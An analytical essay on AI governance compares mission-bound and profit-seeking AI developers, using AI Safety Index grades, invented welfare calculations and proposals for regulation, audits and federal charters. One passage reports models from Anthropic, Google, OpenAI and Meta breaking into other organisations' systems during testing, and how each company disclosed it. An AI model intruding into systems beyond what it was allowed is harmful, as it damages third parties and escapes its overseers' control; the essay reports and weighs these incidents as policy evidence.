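Defenders of Anthropic's approach reply that one company's restraint can change what the others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the aim as a "race to the top". Anthropic would show that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially, and companies would come to compete on safety.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices in order to get hired. His more serious objection is that Anthropic sets its example by racing to build superintelligence, which encourages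 others to race too, and that even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place.

Some practices have spread among developers. Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now have their own, partly because of new laws in America and Europe. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI then made a similar promise.

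Competition has limited that openness, however. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Despite its public mission, Anthropic guarded its trade secrets as an ordinary company would. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the public debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

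Restraint can be worthwhile even if a rival is unlikely to follow. In the example with two developers, society loses 0.14 if one waits alone but gains 2.6 if the rival then waits as well. A board should therefore wait if doing so has even a 6% chance of leading the rival to wait too. The calculation assumes that waiting has no lasting effect on who leads the industry. If waiting let a careless company take the lead, society could lose much more than 0.14.

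Restraint can also support laws that bind everyone. Legislators may take a rule more seriously if a leading company already follows it, and a trial can show whether the rule works in practice. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful partly for that reason. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that governments had to play a larger part. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that suit its own business. Rules that are expensive to follow tend to favour large companies, but Anthropic's main rivals are at least as large.

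Employees of leading developers have asked for something similar in a letter calling for the ability to slow AI down. Mowshowitz supports the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and argues that this ability will require cooperation between companies and eventually between governments. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become. Their proposal concerns future systems, so agreeing with it requires little of a company today.

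### Five developers compared

The *AI Safety Index* lets readers compare mission-bound developers with profit-seeking ones. Seven experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies on evidence that the Future of Life Institute had collected up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and the quality of each company's safety framework. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to produce each company's overall score, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

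| Developer | Who controls the board | Overall score | Governance grade | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | 2.66 (C+) | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its parent | 2.01 (C) | C− | C+ |
| Meta | Shareholders, mainly Mark Zuckerberg | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | 0.65 (F) | F | D− |

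The two mission-bound developers came first and second. But the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is only 0.27, about a fifth of the 1.36 gap between Google DeepMind and xAI. A customer or regulator can therefore infer little about a developer's score from the fact that it has a profit-seeking parent. No company scored higher than a D+ on preparing for the most extreme risks.

The comparison is also partly circular. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so a mission-bound developer earns some of its marks for being mission-bound. Without the governance area, the other five letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI. The order stays the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind almost disappears.

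The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on what companies disclosed and could not verify their claims independently. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered its survey, but xAI did not. A secretive company may be more careful than its score suggests, although outsiders cannot confirm this. The Index measures safety practices and openness rather than the whole balance of social benefits and costs. For example, a company would not lose marks for needlessly withholding a medical model that could have helped patients.

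The developers look more alike in their testing accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in which models from two mission-bound companies (OpenAI and Anthropic) and two profit-seeking ones (Meta and Google) broke into other organisations' systems. The incidents came to light between July and September 2026.

The companies differed more in how they disclosed the incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it did not name. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Meta blamed a configuration error during testing by an outside firm. OpenAI learned of its models' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced it. Anthropic's disclosure record looks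 better than Google's, but OpenAI's is not clearly better.

KTVU's list contains no such incident at xAI. The company may have been careful or lucky, but a developer that tests less also finds fewer problems, and the Index's reviewers reported large gaps in xAI's tests of dangerous capabilities.

### DeepMind and xAI

Two of the profit-seeking developers once had, or wanted, a structure with a public mission. One was DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021. One of their ideas was a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting them that independence.

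DeepMind's leaders asked for control of a business that another company already owned and paid for, so Google had little reason to agree. Anthropic's founders designed their trust while they still controlled the company and could tell new investors to accept it or stay away. A mission-bound structure is much easier to create before a profit-seeking owner arrives than after. The Index's reviewers still find it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

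Musk's xAI moved in the opposite direction. It began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024, about three months before Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI had no mission guardian with the power to block the change on the public's behalf.

These two histories help separate the effect of a company's legal form from that of its founders' motives. DeepMind's founders wanted a mission-bound structure but did not get one, and the company still scores almost as well as OpenAI. xAI's founder adopted PBC status and later dropped it, and the company fails. Both cases suggest that the people in charge matter more than the legal form. But xAI's PBC status never gave anyone outside Musk's control the power to choose directors, so its history is not evidence against a trust like Anthropic's or a nonprofit parent like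 OpenAI's.

### Why five companies cannot settle the question

If legal form had no connection with safety and the five developers were ranked at random, the two mission-bound ones would still take the top two places one time in ten. That is the most favourable ranking they could get, so a comparison of these five can never meet the usual scientific standard, which requires a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. Adding the four other companies in the Index would lower the probability to one in 36, but three of those are Chinese and one is French, and they operate under different laws and have different customers and resources.

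Selection bias affects this comparison too, because Anthropic's founders would probably have run an ordinary corporation more cautiously than Musk runs xAI. No event like the change in hospital payments that Duggan studied has affected many AI developers while leaving everything else unchanged. OpenAI changed its legal form in 2025 and kept the same chief executive, but its models also became much more capable in that period, so a change in its behaviour could have had several causes.

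Similar behaviour among competing developers does not prove that legal form is unimportant, because developers also influence one another. If Anthropic's example persuades Google to test more carefully, the two companies will look alike even though Anthropic's structure made a difference. They will also look alike if pressure from Google makes Anthropic less careful. To tell these two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how Google would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed.

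### Rules for every developer

A law that applied to every developer would remove the need to trust rivals. If everyone in the invented example had to test for two months, no competitor could undo the benefit, and society would gain 1.3 billion from each delay whatever the company's legal form. Each company would also lose less profit, because its rivals could not take its customers while it waited. But the same law would do harm if it covered much safer models, such as the one with a 0.1% risk. A regulator would therefore also have to estimate the risks.

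In his November essay, Amodei proposes several such rules for the United States. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei wants these rules to add to companies' liability for harm rather than replace it.

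Lifland supports giving the government power to block models despite "many huge problems" with it, because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public interest. He disagrees with Amodei about how much a national law can achieve. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

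Others worry more about slowing down without good reason. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the costs. They want rules that target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and that leave people free to benefit from existing AI. They also want rules that don't put more cautious developers at a disadvantage. A tax on reported safety incidents would do so, for example, because a company could avoid it by not looking for incidents.

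Requiring risk reports may not achieve much on its own. Mowshowitz worries that Meta or xAI could satisfy the wording of such a rule while ignoring its purpose, and thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do the same if they chose to. The rule also needs someone who can judge the reports and impose a penalty.

In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement covers all five developers in the comparison. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and four of these companies have already weakened earlier voluntary pledges to pause. But all six made these promises at the same time and to the same government, so none of them has to go first.

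An auditor whom a company can replace has a reason not to upset its managers, so much will depend on whom the auditors answer to. Mother Jones notes that AI companies still decide whether to let outside evaluators in, which makes those evaluators far less independent than bank examiners. If auditors could see confidential evidence without publishing it, they could also reduce the problem METR had at Anthropic, where the fear of helping competitors kept the evidence from the public.

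### Favouring mission-bound developers

Governments could instead help mission-bound developers compete. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators might treat a company more lightly if its structure gave good reason to trust it. This would reward founders for accepting limits on their power, and might make up for some of the capital they lose by doing so. In the invented example, testing reduces the company's profit by 0.5 billion, so exempting it from unnecessary paperwork that costs 0.5 billion would leave it no worse off than a rival that skipped the tests.

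Companies could adopt the label without the substance, as xAI did, so lighter treatment would have to depend on features that are harder to imitate, such as mission guardians who choose the directors, have their own expert staff and can stop a release. Even then, exempting a company from safety tests because it has a trustworthy board would remove evidence of whether that trust was justified.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein also raise the possibility of federal charters. Congress could set the charter terms for the largest AI developers, as it does for national banks, and require a duty to the public or a mission guardian. A developer could not then escape the requirement by moving its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. A charter could not give directors good judgement, and Congress might write the duty as vaguely as Delaware did. But Congress could let a public official sue over a breach,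 which Delaware's PBC statute does not allow.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein's idea of having the government appoint some directors would give mission guardians somebody to answer to, but it would also bring politics into the boardroom. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, an administration appointee might well have voted to accept the contract. One or two such directors could pass on information and raise objections without controlling the result, which is presumably why McDonnell and Rozenshtein would not give the government a majority.

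Favouring these companies could add to the false sense of security that McDonnell and Rozenshtein fear. Suppose five developers each face the invented release decision. If two mission-bound ones test voluntarily and rivals undo none of the benefit, society gains 2.6 billion. A law that made all five test would bring society 6.5 billion. If that law had a 50% chance of passing without the two companies' example, their voluntary testing would be better for society unless it reduced the chance to below about 17%.

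Competition narrows this wide margin. If rivals cancel out 40% of the two companies' reduction in harm, and the cost of waiting stays fixed, their voluntary testing is worth only 0.68 billion. Their example would then do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of the law from 50% to less than about 44%. So the critics who think rivals undo most of what a careful developer achieves also have the most reason to worry that the developer's reputation will delay a law.

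What a mission-bound developer tells legislators partly determines whether it reassures them. Amodei has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws. OpenAI's record is less clear, because the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by OpenAI's leaders did not match the company's commercial conduct or its position on legislation. The institute found the same mismatch at Google DeepMind and xAI.
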